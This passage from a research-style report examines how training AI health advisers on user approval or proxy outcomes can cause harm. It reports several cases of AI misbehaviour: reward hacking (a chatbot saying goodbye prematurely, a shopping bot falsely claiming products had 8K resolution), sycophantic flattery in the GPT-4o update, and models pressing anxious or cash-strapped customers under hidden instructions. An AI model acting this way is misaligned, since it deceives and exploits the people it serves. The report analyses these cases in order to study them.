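A later experiment with simulated audiences found smaller effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used an audience's preferences among sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts to train two small models. Misleading or harmful content increased in nine of ten cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Most of the rates were low before training. With one training method, the share of social media posts that encouraged harmful behavior rose from 1.6% to 1.9% in one model and from 1.0% to 1.4% in the other. In the tenth case,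 disinformation in one model's social media posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

### Training on real people's reactions

Meta tested a similar idea on users of its Meta AI chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the "Love" reaction that users can give an answer. Only about 0.1% of answers receive one, so the researchers trained a program to predict which answers would. They added the program's score to separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to versions of the chatbot that gave the score different weights.

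| Weight on the Love score | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart when a pleasant conversation ends, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The most heavily optimized version began saying goodbye in conversations that weren't over. This is a small, clear case of reward hacking, and specifically of causal Goodhart, because a farewell is a sign of a satisfying conversation but doesn't cause one.

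Other weaknesses of the Love score would matter more in health advice. The prediction program sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, and it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Love scores also tended to be lower when safety scores were higher. Both optimized versions ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often as the original. Most of those questions were probably offers of more help rather than questions about medical history. Still, a health adviser trained on Love scores could learn to skip questions that people find tiresome, including those that would reveal a pregnancy or an eating disorder.

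Han and colleagues did not report the lying or encouragement of self-harm that Williams and colleagues saw. Their chatbot was also trained with rewards for helpfulness and safety, which may have prevented such behavior. But they did not report testing whether vulnerable users received different answers, so their results do not show whether chatbots target these users outside simulations.

In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries returned to judge models trained on ratings that they and others had given two years earlier. They talked with four models at once without knowing which was which, and preferred the ones trained on ratings. Another AI scored the models on scales from 1 to 10. Those trained on ratings scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy, 0.63 points higher for acting like a friend, and 0.46 points higher for giving specific answers.

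The same participants rewarded usefulness more than flattery. With answer length held constant, each extra point of specificity was associated with a rating about 4.9 points higher out of 100, compared with 2.3 for each extra point of sycophancy. The models therefore learned something useful from the feedback as well as learning to flatter. The study did not measure whether either quality helped the participants later.

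The study also offers evidence on how well the simulated users in some experiments stand in for real people. A language model played each participant, held its own conversations and ranked the four models. In aggregate, the simulated rankings matched the human ones almost perfectly, and simulated users rewarded sycophancy about as much as real people did. But they picked the participant's own favorite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Simulated users therefore seem a fair guide to whether approval favors flattery in general, but they are a much weaker guide to which individuals will reward it, and targeting depends on those individual differences.

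### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT‑4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, attributed the problem to the company's excessive focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a longer and more tentative explanation. The GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the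 ratings had probably made the shift worse.

OpenAI had evidence of the problem before the release. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about its tone. But the automated tests and a small user trial generally looked good. OpenAI's release checks did not test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users' response over the testers' doubts.

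The user trial was a poor check on this fault. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. If training on thumbs ratings had made the model please people in the moment, it would tend to score well in a trial judged partly by the same kind of rating.

This is the best-documented case of a widely used chatbot going wrong after its developer added user ratings to the reward. But we can't tell how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no results for the same update without the ratings. OpenAI also thinks the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

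*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, describes a user in this episode who pretended to have an eating disorder and received affirmations that praised hunger. But the user's request may explain the reply just as well as the thumbs data does. To tell which explains it, someone would have to give the same request to the version from before the update.

### Rewards for cheap treatment and stable patients

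Rewards based on medical measurements can fail in similar ways. In the insulin simulation described earlier, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a program trained to save money did far worse on health than an ordinary treatment policy. Every five minutes, the program receives the last four hours of a simulated patient's blood sugar levels and insulin doses, then chooses the next dose. A full run covers 20 days of treatment, or 5,760 decisions.

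*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) used the same task with a reward based on the cost of insulin and hospital visits, and its program also sacrificed health to save money. Every dose of insulin costs money, but a dangerous blood sugar level costs nothing unless it leads to a hospital visit, so the program could presumably save money by allowing more risk. Policies that were best for the patient scored poorly because they were expensive. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which the reward is based only on expected costs and the goal only on health risk.

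The conflict depends partly on how researchers set up the task. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) had introduced the task in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* with the roles reversed. Their program minimized health risk and ignored the treatment's cost to the patient, which they also counted as a failure. The simulation shows that a program will neglect whatever its reward omits, but not that a hospital would choose such a reward.

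In *MEDR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) used past hospital records to train programs that choose intensive care treatments for sepsis, breathing failure and kidney failure. Survival is the obvious reward, but it is known only at the end of a stay and depends heavily on luck, because a sturdy patient may survive poor decisions. Researchers therefore often add smaller rewards for stable vital signs during the stay. According to Xu and colleagues, a program can earn these rewards by keeping a patient safe without helping them improve toward discharge.

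Suppose the bonus each hour equals a health score between 0 and 1, and the patient starts at 0.6. A program that holds the patient at 0.6 for 48 hours earns 28.8. A program that raises the score steadily to 1.0 over ten hours and then discharges the patient earns about 8. If both patients survive, the survival reward is the same, so the program with slower care earns more in total.

The researchers' system, medR, pays for changes in health instead:

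*reward = discounted health score after treatment − health score before treatment − cost of the treatment*

Without the discount and the treatment penalty, holding the patient steady now earns 0 and the recovery earns 0.4. The health score in medR also shrinks over time, so early improvement counts for more. The treatment penalty matters because programs trained on conventional rewards tended to choose higher doses, which can make vital signs look better now and cause toxic effects later.

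The reasoning is convincing, but the evidence that the programs stalled patients is indirect. No patient received care from them. The researchers inferred stalling because the simple rewards tracked survival well but did not track how efficiently treatment improved patients' vital signs. They also cite low estimated performance, but those estimates only partly support this inference. For breathing failure, medR scored −18.4 and the simple combination of rewards −24.3, where higher is better. For kidney failure, medR's better version scored −34.7 and the simple combination −35.6, with wide margins of error that overlapped almost completely. The scores came from a reward written by a language model, and by that measure even the hospitals' own doctors did worse than every trained program.

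### A better average with a worse-off subgroup

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) studied an AI coach that could analyze people's health data, search the web and send reminders. Seven students rated 280 of its responses. From these records, the researchers estimated how the coach would have scored if it had always used one of these tools or never used one. Always using a tool raised the estimated combined score from 0.044 to 0.304.

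The researchers also divided users by health literacy (their ability to find and use health information) and by their confidence in coping with difficulties. The table shows the estimated effect of always using a tool compared with never using one. The objective score depends mainly on whether the tools worked, with 1 for a success and −1 for a failure.

| Users | Change in objective score | Change in satisfaction, in standard deviations |
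|---|---|---|
| High literacy, low confidence | +0.595 | +0.525 |
| High literacy, high confidence | +0.575 | −0.107 |
| Low literacy, low confidence | +0.165 | −0.431 |
| Low literacy, high confidence | −0.315 | −1.436 |

A coach that adopted the policy with the best average would have served the last group much worse. A drop of 1.4 standard deviations in satisfaction would be very large if real. But with seven people in four groups, at least one group had only one member, so the figures could reflect individual quirks.

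Even the better average is doubtful, because always using a tool scored higher than never using one only on the combined score, which weights the objective score and satisfaction differently according to literacy. It did slightly worse on each measure separately.

The harm in this study was lower ratings and failed tools, not illness. The researchers compared hypothetical policies without training one, so the coach didn't learn anything during the study. The study is best taken as a small example of a general risk. If a company reports only average results, a group that does badly can go unnoticed, as Williams and colleagues' 2% of vulnerable users would.

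### Dangerous diet advice from chatbots

In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, a US nonprofit, took its chatbot Tessa offline after users reported that it had recommended cutting calories and aiming for weekly weight loss. This advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, though a doctor might give it to a patient with obesity. Tessa originally used replies that experts wrote in advance, and the company running it later added generative AI. Nothing in that history suggests that Tessa learned from users' weights.

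A Chinese press account describes a user who lost 20 kg in 45 days on an AI-generated plan and ended up in hospital. The user lost about 3.1 kg a week, roughly one and a half times the median rate among the people who died on liquid-protein diets. A system that learned from recorded weights would have scored this result among its best.

That doesn't mean such a system produced the plan. Chatbots learn from text that includes crash diets and enthusiastic accounts by people who tried them, so a chatbot may repeat bad advice it was never rewarded for giving. If the text over-represents successful dieters, as the Amazon reviews did, reporting bias can influence the advice without any feedback loop.

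Chatbots also tend to do what users ask. Someone who requests the fastest possible way to lose 20 kg may get exactly that. Approval training could have strengthened this tendency, but developers also deliberately teach chatbots to follow instructions.

In other cases the chatbot lacks information about the user. The DiRECT diabetes trial put people on about 850 kcal a day with good results, but it excluded anyone who was pregnant or had an eating disorder. A chatbot that suggests a similar diet without asking about either could help some users but endanger others.

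Even advice that seems aimed at vulnerable people can come from instructions rather than training on feedback. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer assistants in 540 everyday decisions, including some about health. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended by itself. Then they added a sentence to its hidden instructions telling it to get the customer to choose the other option. Fourteen models pushed that option, and 12 used a customer's distress or money trouble as an argument for it.

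Across nine open models, customers who said they were very anxious were 6.7 percentage points more likely to meet such pressure than those who said they were calm, after the researchers subtracted the difference that existed without the hidden goal. For customers short of money, the figure was 10.4 points. But customers who said they knew little about the subject met slightly less pressure than those who said they knew a lot. GPT-6.1-sol, the exception among the 15 models, pushed the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies.

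These conversations could look much like those in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, but here the cause was one sentence in the instructions. Researchers therefore can't tell from a transcript alone why a chatbot gave harmful advice. They would have to change one possible cause at a time and see whether the advice changes.

| Possible cause | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Training text | The model gives the same advice before any training on feedback |
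| Compliance with the request | The advice becomes safer when the user asks for a healthy diet instead of a fast one |
| Missing information | The advice becomes safer when the user mentions age, illness or an eating disorder |
| Hidden instructions | The advice becomes safer without them |
| Training on approval | The advice gets worse as ratings count for more in training |
| Learning from weight loss | The advice gets more extreme as the system receives more users' weights, but not in a copy that never receives them |

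Harmful advice can have more than one cause at once. For example, a model might learn about a crash diet from its training text, then recommend it more often because users who ask for fast results rate that advice highly.

### What direct evidence would look like

The most direct test would compare two copies of the same model, only one of them trained on users' reported weight loss. Testers would ask both copies the same diet questions, writing as a healthy adult, a 15-year-old, a pregnant woman or someone with an eating disorder. Dietitians who did not know which copy had written each answer would record the daily calories, the rate of weight loss and any missing warnings. If the copy trained on weight loss gave harsher advice, and the advice got harsher as weight loss counted for more in training, that training would be the likely cause. Meta compared three versions of its chatbot in this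 way, using users' heart reactions instead of weight loss.

The testers would have to include enough vulnerable users. Suppose that 2% of an app's users are vulnerable and that its advice seriously harms a quarter of them, while 0.2% of other users suffer similar harm for unrelated reasons. With a safe version of the app, 0.2% of all users would suffer such harm. A trial that recruited users at random would need about 3,000 people on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If everyone in the trial were vulnerable, about 30 on each version would be enough.

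Deliberately giving suspect advice to 30 people with eating disorders would be unethical, so researchers have to start with the test conversations. These can show that a system learned to give dangerous advice, but not that anyone followed it. To find out whether people did, researchers could use staged releases, in which companies already give a new version to a random share of users. They would need to follow everyone who started, including people who deleted the app, and look for harm in records kept independently of the app, as the Swedish gallstone study did with its national patient register.

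## Can the outcome signal be improved?

The diet app from the earlier examples learns from users' answers to one question in week eight. Its developers could change that signal by collecting ratings only after people have seen what the advice leads to, subtracting a penalty for later effects, predicting long-term results from several early measures, or measuring results better. Researchers have tried all four approaches, though mostly outside dieting.

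### Rating advice after seeing its consequences

Someone who rates advice as soon as they receive it has to guess how it will turn out. The advice can influence that guess, so a chatbot can earn good ratings by raising false hopes. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, in which evaluators see simulated consequences before they rate the advice. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes dangerous.

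They tested it on chatbots that advise people about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, training has five steps:

1. A simulated customer wants a product with some feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot has a table of the features and prices of three products, but the customer has to ask about the features.
2. After talking with the chatbot, the customer buys one of the products or none.
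3. A language model acting as a *world model* simulates what happens next, such as the customer finding out whether the television has 8K resolution.
4. An evaluator, also a language model in these experiments, compares two such episodes and picks the one with the better service.
5. Training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely.

Ordinary training on ratings skips the third step. The world model can make its forecast without seeing the conversation, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

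With ordinary training, the simulated customers grew more satisfied while the advice got worse, until they would have done better on average by buying nothing. The chatbot learned to claim that products had 8K resolution when none did. When training used feedback given with hindsight, satisfaction and usefulness rose together.

The researchers then had 200 real people shop with one chatbot or the other. The usefulness score is 1 if the customer bought the cheapest product that met their requirement, less if they overpaid, 0 if they bought nothing, and −1 if they bought a product that didn't meet it.

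| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after buyers learned what they had bought | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

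This method suits shopping because the correct answers are in a table. Nobody has such a table for a diet's effects over ten years, so the simulation can show a harm only if the world model already contains knowledge of it. A world model trained on medical writing from before 1989 would probably have predicted that heart patients would live longer on the drugs that killed people in CAST. Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate world model still gives the chatbot no incentive to mislead, but training with one would favor advice that works only in its forecasts. A model trained today could show evaluators the gallstones and regained weight that researchers have documented, but not a harm that nobody has discovered.

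Rare harms are a problem even if the world model predicts them. In the earlier invented example, 20% of users on each of two diet plans keep weight off for two years, and serious harm affects 0.2% of users on plan A and 2% on plan B. Suppose an evaluator sees one simulated user of each plan, prefers lasting success to no success and no success to serious harm, and flips a coin when the results are the same. Plan A would win only 50.7% of the comparisons. If 22% of B's users kept the weight off, B would win slightly more often than A, although it would still do more harm than good by the values in that example. These comparisons record which result was better but not by how much. Evaluators would need to see the full range of outcomes for each plan, with some indication of how serious each one is.

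Liang and colleagues also warn that a simple simulation may miss consequences that unfold in stages over a long time, such as those of a diet.

### Charging for delayed effects

If developers know that an action tends to cause problems later, they can subtract a penalty from the reward as soon as the system takes it. The Oralytics app, which encourages people to brush their teeth, works this way. An electric toothbrush records each brushing, and twice a day a reinforcement learning program decides whether to send the user a message.

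The program is a simple kind that considers only the immediate reward. The designers assumed that a message could only help the next brushing, so a program rewarded for brushing alone would tend to send one every time. But people who get too many messages start to ignore them. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, therefore defined the reward as:

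*R = Q − C*

Here *Q* is brushing quality, the number of seconds spent brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard. It has a maximum of 180, so that the program doesn't encourage overbrushing. *C* is the cost of wearing the user out. It is zero if the app sends no message, and otherwise depends on the past week:

| Condition when the app sends a message | Cost |
|---|---|
| The user has been brushing well (average quality above 111) and has received messages more than about 50% of the time | 100 |
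| The user has received messages more than about 80% of the time, however well they brush | 100 |

The penalties are added together if both conditions hold. Both averages give more weight to recent days. Suppose a message adds 20 seconds of good brushing. The program gains 20 by sending it to someone who has had few messages lately, but loses 80 by sending it to a poor brusher who has been sent one almost every time, so it learns not to send messages in the second case.

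Experts on the team chose the thresholds. The threshold of 111, for example, was the median brushing time in seconds in an earlier study. To choose the weights of 100, the researchers built simulated users from the brushing records of 13 people. Those people had never received messages, so the researchers had to assume how well messages would work and how quickly users would tire of them. In the mildest version, tired users responded 20% less, and in the harshest they stopped responding. The researchers ran 100 simulated trials for each of many pairs of weights, then looked at average brushing and the brushing of users near the bottom. Having no penalty gave the worst result in every version. The best weights varied, so the researchers picked 100 and 100 as a compromise and planned to reconsider them before the real trial.

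This support is weaker than it seems, because the simulated users tired of messages under the same two conditions that trigger the penalty. The simulation could show that the penalty works if people behave that way, but not whether they do.

The main trial began in fall 2023 with 70 participants, who each used the app for 70 days. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes the deployment as successful, but that is an engineering result and doesn't show that the cost term made anyone brush better. The trial's main analysis can't show this either, because it compares brushing after a message with brushing after no message, and the same reward applies to everyone. Testing the cost term would require a second group whose program learned from *Q* alone.

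A diet app could use the same method by penalizing a plan for every week a user spends below 800 kcal a day. In the two-plan example, 60 of every 100 users answered yes on plan B and 40 on plan A, so any penalty on B greater than 0.2 successes per user would put A ahead. But the developers would have to know that B deserved a penalty, and they could not learn that from the users' answers.

### Predicting long-term results from several early measures

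One early measure may be a poor guide to the future, but several together may be a better one. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed a method for combining them, the *surrogate index*. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, explain how it works. Analysts first take records of people whose long-term results they know and fit a formula that predicts those results from early measures and from traits recorded at the start, such as age. They then run a short experiment with a new treatment, apply the formula to everyone in it, and calculate:

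*predicted long-term effect = average prediction in the treated group − average prediction in the control group*

The answer is correct only under certain assumptions, and two matter most here. *Surrogacy* means that once the analysts know a person's early measures and starting traits, knowing which treatment the person received doesn't help them predict the long-term result. This is Prentice's criterion with the starting traits added. *Comparability* means that early measures predict long-term results in the same way in the new experiment as in the old records.

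Both could fail for a new kind of diet. Suppose old records show that weight loss after two years equals 0.4 times the weight lost by week eight, plus 0.5 kg for each hour of weekly exercise. The app tests a new diet against a familiar one.

| | New diet | Familiar diet |
|---|---|---|
| Weight lost by week eight | 10 kg | 5 kg |
| Weekly exercise | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Predicted loss after two years | 4.5 kg | 3.5 kg |
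| Actual loss if surrogacy fails | 2.5 kg | 3.5 kg |
| Actual loss if comparability fails | 2.5 kg | 2.5 kg |
| Actual loss if both fail | 0.5 kg | 2.5 kg |

Surrogacy fails here because the new diet wastes muscle, which the app doesn't measure, and the lost muscle leads people to regain an extra 2 kg. Comparability fails because the people in the old records had a dietitian to help them keep weight off. Without one, people keep off only 0.2 kg after two years for each kilogram they lose early. The early data look the same in every case, so the app would always predict a 1 kg advantage for the new diet.

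Such a formula would probably have been badly wrong about the liquid-protein diets of the 1970s. Someone who had fitted it to people dieting on ordinary food would have seen the large weight losses on liquid protein and predicted healthier hearts.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) found evidence against both assumptions in 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. A common reason they fail is that people stay exposed to a change after the short measurement period ends, as dieters do if they remain on a plan after week eight. The paper proposes learning from past experiments instead of past individuals. Its method finds earlier experiments whose effects over the first 20 days resemble those of the new one, then uses their effects on day 55 to predict the new experiment's effect on that day. On DoorDash's data, this improved on the other methods tested.

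The approach needs many completed long experiments, which DoorDash has and a diet app probably doesn't. It also depends on which measure the analysts use to match diets. If they used early weight loss, the liquid-protein diets would resemble today's supervised formula diets, because people lose weight at about the same rate on both.

Margueritte and colleagues address a different weakness of the surrogate index, which is that it uses traits recorded before treatment. Regulators generally don't accept those traits as part of a trial's endpoint, partly because researchers could use them to manipulate the result. The team therefore learns a score from early measures alone and fixes it before the trial begins. Their best method simulates each past participant's early measures with and without the treatment, then chooses the score whose change best matches the predicted change in the outcome.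 An ordinary regression would choose the score that best predicts the outcome, but that score can rely on measures the treatment doesn't change.

The new method was tested on data from a real trial of an early childhood program for premature babies with low birth weight. It used measurements up to age two to predict the program's effect on IQ at age three. In the data held back for testing, the actual effect was 6.5 points. The new method was off by 1.35 points on average, compared with 1.70 and 2.32 for two versions of the surrogate index, although the margins of error overlapped heavily. Every method correctly predicted a benefit.

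The test was favorable because the researchers learned the score from 70% of the children and tested it on the rest. Both groups came from the same trial of the same treatment, so comparability was almost guaranteed. The simulated tests were also favorable, because the treatment affected the outcome only through the early measures. The researchers acknowledge that no score of this kind can fully capture the effect of a treatment that also acts by another route. The surrogate paradox often arises from such additional routes.

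A more cautious method starts from an estimate that doesn't assume surrogacy and uses early measures only as far as they seem to reduce the error. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method loses little accuracy when the early measures are misleading. But it needs the real long-term outcome for at least some participants. It also assumes that, among people with the same treatment, traits and early measures, those who drop out do no better or worse than those who stay. That assumption is false if people leave a diet app because they have started regaining weight.

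### Measuring results better

A recent trial of an automated health coach avoided many of the faults in the diet app's record. The US Diabetes Prevention Program offers a year of coaching on diet and exercise to people with prediabetes, whose blood sugar is high but below the diabetic range. Sweetch, a phone app that comes with a wireless scale, delivers a version of the program without a human coach. It uses reinforcement learning to adapt its prompts to each user's behavior.

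Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, randomly assigned 368 adults with prediabetes and excess weight to the app or to remote human coaches. To succeed, participants had to keep their long-term blood sugar (HbA1c) below the diabetic threshold of 6.5% all year and meet at least one of the three targets in the table at 12 months. The figures for the separate targets and for completion come from the review *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*.

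| | App | Human coaches |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the overall goal | 58 of 183 (31.7%) | 59 of 185 (31.9%) |
| Lost at least 5% of their weight | 16.9% | 20.0% |
| Lost at least 4% and exercised at least 150 minutes a week | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| Lowered HbA1c by at least 0.2 percentage points (130 people per group) | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Started the program | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Completed the program | 63.9% | 50.3% |

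The overall percentages include people who never started. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention* (Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team planned to limit reporting bias. Coordinators tried to keep people in the study even if they had given up on the program, and paid them for each visit. The team enrolled enough people to allow for losing a quarter of them. Staff weighed participants and tested their blood, and wrist monitors recorded exercise for one week a month. Staff graded any adverse events from mild to fatal, and an independent board reviewed them.

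The app's own records would have made the results look better. In *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026) divided 151 app users into thirds by how many days they had opened the app. The odds of reaching the goal were 2.6 times as high in the most active third as in the least active third (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 6.0). Using the app may have helped, or people who were doing well may have kept opening it. Either way, a company that surveyed only its active users would have overestimated the app's success.

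EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients* reports that participants rated human coaching higher in every respect, and that 46.5% of the app group would have preferred a human coach. A system trained on satisfaction would therefore have favored human coaches, while one trained on completion rates would have favored the app, even though participants were about equally likely to reach the goal with either.

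The app and human coaching may differ more than the two percentages suggest. The researchers had decided in advance to call the app no worse than human coaching if they could rule out a success rate more than 15 percentage points lower. They ruled out a rate more than 8.2 points lower. If human coaches succeed with 32% of people, the app's true rate could be as low as about 24%.

The trial also had no untreated group, so it can't show how many people would have reached the goal without any program. An HbA1c reading can fall by 0.2 points by chance. Abusamaan and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which similar programs reduced new cases of diabetes by 41% compared with usual care, which is good reason to think that human coaching generally works. But 17% of the people assigned to human coaches in this trial never started, which made the human-coached program easier to match.

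The goal still consists of proxies. *Can AI Replace Human Coaches for Diabetes Prevention?* (ConscienHealth, 2025) reports that an editorial published with the trial made this point, because the trial's main result didn't measure how many people developed diabetes. HbA1c and weight are reasonable proxies, but the trial can't show whether the two groups will have the same number of heart attacks or amputations in 20 years.

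The trial was also too small to provide much information about rare harms. Even if none of the 183 people in the app group had come to serious harm, the true rate could have been as high as 1.6%. Like DiRECT, it excluded people who were pregnant or had an eating disorder.

The trial also doesn't show that the learning program inside the app helped. The review *Artificial intelligence in obesity management* points out that the researchers compared two complete programs. The scale, the lessons or the weight chart may have produced most of the benefit, and users rated weight and activity tracking as the most helpful features. To test the learning program, researchers would have to give some users the same app with prompts on a fixed schedule.

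### The cost of waiting

All these repairs work better with real long-term results, which take time to collect. Suppose 1,000 people start a new diet plan each month, and 5% of those still using the app leave it each month.

| When the app measures results | People who start the plan before the first results arrive | Of the first 1,000 users, those still there to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two months | 2,000 | About 900 |
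| One year | 12,000 | About 540 |
| Two years | 24,000 | About 290 |

If the plan seriously harms 2% of its users, waiting two years for the first results will expose about 480 people to that harm. The app will also have answers from fewer than a third of its first users, and those who answer probably won't be representative. Asking later can therefore produce a more biased record than asking early, unless someone follows up with the people who left.

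The advice may also change before the results arrive. The diabetes trial enrolled its first participants in October 2021, and its results appeared four years later. The manufacturer could update the app during the trial and added features such as meal tracking. The results therefore cover a mixture of versions, and testing the latest one would require a new trial.

Developers can use different time horizons for benefits and harms. An app could count a serious harm against a plan on the day someone reports it, but wait a year before crediting the plan with a success. A dangerous plan's score would then fall quickly if its harms appeared early. Slower harms such as bone loss would still take months to show up, and identifying a better plan would take a year.

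## How much should expert knowledge count against reported success?

Slow harms may take years to appear in an app's records, but doctors may already know about some of them from trials, physiology and their own patients. The *expert prior* is what experts believe before the app's data arrive. The app's developers have to decide how much data it should take to change that belief.

For that they need to know how strong the belief is. Suppose experts estimate that an unsupervised severe diet seriously harms 2% of users. One harmed person among 50 would give that estimate, and so would 20 among 1,000, but the second estimate is much harder to overturn. Developers can therefore store a prior as a rate plus a strength, where the strength is the number of users the belief is worth. If the app learns what happened to every new user, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, amounts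 to pooling the old and new users:

*updated harm rate = (harmed users behind the prior + newly harmed users) ÷ (users behind the prior + new users)*

After 200 new users with no serious harm, the estimate from the weaker prior falls from 2% to 1/250, or 0.4%, while the estimate from the stronger prior falls only to 20/1,200, or 1.7%.

### What 200 reports without a harm can show

An app rarely learns what happened to everyone. Suppose 200 users report success and none mentions a serious harm. If the experts are right and all users are equally likely to report, each report has a 98% chance of coming from an unharmed user. The chance that all 200 do is:

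*0.98²⁰⁰ = 0.018, or 1.8%*

That looks like strong evidence against the experts. But suppose harmed users are only a tenth as likely to report. Of every 1,000 users, 980 are unharmed and 20 are harmed, so for every 980 reports from unharmed users there will be about 2 from harmed ones. The chance of 200 reports without a harm is then:

*(980 ÷ 982)²⁰⁰ = 0.665, or 66.5%*

The experts would expect this silence two times out of three, so it says little about whether they are wrong.

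To see how far the reports should change anyone's mind, compare the experts' estimate with a rival estimate of 0.2%. Bayes' rule for two rival beliefs is:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of the reports if the experts are right ÷ chance if the rival is right)*

| | Everyone equally likely to report | Harmed users a tenth as likely |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 200 reports without a harm if the true rate is 2% | 1.8% | 66.5% |
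| The same if the true rate is 0.2% | 67.0% | 96.1% |
| Probability that the experts are right, starting from 90% | 19% | 86% |

The same 200 reports can nearly overturn the experts' view or barely affect it, depending on how likely harmed users are to report, which can't be determined from the reports. If the harm is sudden death, no harmed user can report it, so the absence of harm reports is no evidence of safety. A single mention of harm would matter a lot. If harmed users are a tenth as likely to report as others, one mention in 200 reports suggests a true harm rate of about 4.8%, although one case is too few for a firm estimate.

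### Putting expert knowledge into an AI system

A simple program that chooses among diet plans can start with numbers like these, if experts can supply them. But experts and theories often can't predict human behavior in enough detail to choose between similar options, as Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* They asked language models and human raters to predict how users would respond in four behavior-change programs, three for quitting smoking and one for mental well-being. The language models' predictions were about as useful as the human raters', but neither was as useful as data from real users. Experts may therefore be better at warning about a dangerous diet than at predicting which of two reminders will get someone to exercise.

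In a language model, the starting model can act as the prior. Developers often train a model to maximize:

*average reward − β × distance from the starting model*

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets how much each unit of distance costs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that this training approximates Bayes' rule, with the reward as the evidence:

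*new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(reward ÷ β)*

Suppose a model recommends a crash diet 1% of the time and a moderate diet otherwise, and users' approval gives the crash diet a reward of 1 and the moderate diet 0. Training raises the crash diet's share to 2.7% with β = 1 and to 60% with β = 0.2. If developers first train the model on expert answers and cut the starting share to 0.01%, the final share with β = 0.2 is only 1.5%.

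This protection depends on what the starting model has learned. A model that learned to recommend crash diets from its training text has a prior that favors them more than any doctor would. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also cites experiments in which the penalty let a model earn more proxy reward at a given distance from the starting model, but no more true reward. A similar penalty did help in the insulin simulation described earlier, where it kept the program close to an ordinary treatment policy.

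Developers can also use a *rubric*, a list of criteria for scoring an answer. Another AI usually grades the answers. Suppose a rubric for diet advice gives 5 points for asking about pregnancy, 3 for recommending medical supervision, and a penalty of 8 for suggesting fewer than 800 kcal a day to someone without supervision. Avoiding the penalty counts as earning 8 points, and the reward is the share of the 16 possible points earned. An answer that asks about pregnancy, doesn't mention supervision and doesn't suggest such a low intake earns (5 + 8)/16, or 0.81.

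Expert input seems to improve rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that models learned more from AI-written rubrics when the AI could consult a reference answer while writing them.

### How a model can game a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 12,519 medical questions, each with its own rubric. They used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, in one run and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in another. They checked both graders against a panel of three more capable models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On medical criteria, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority 83% of the time and the stronger one 92%.

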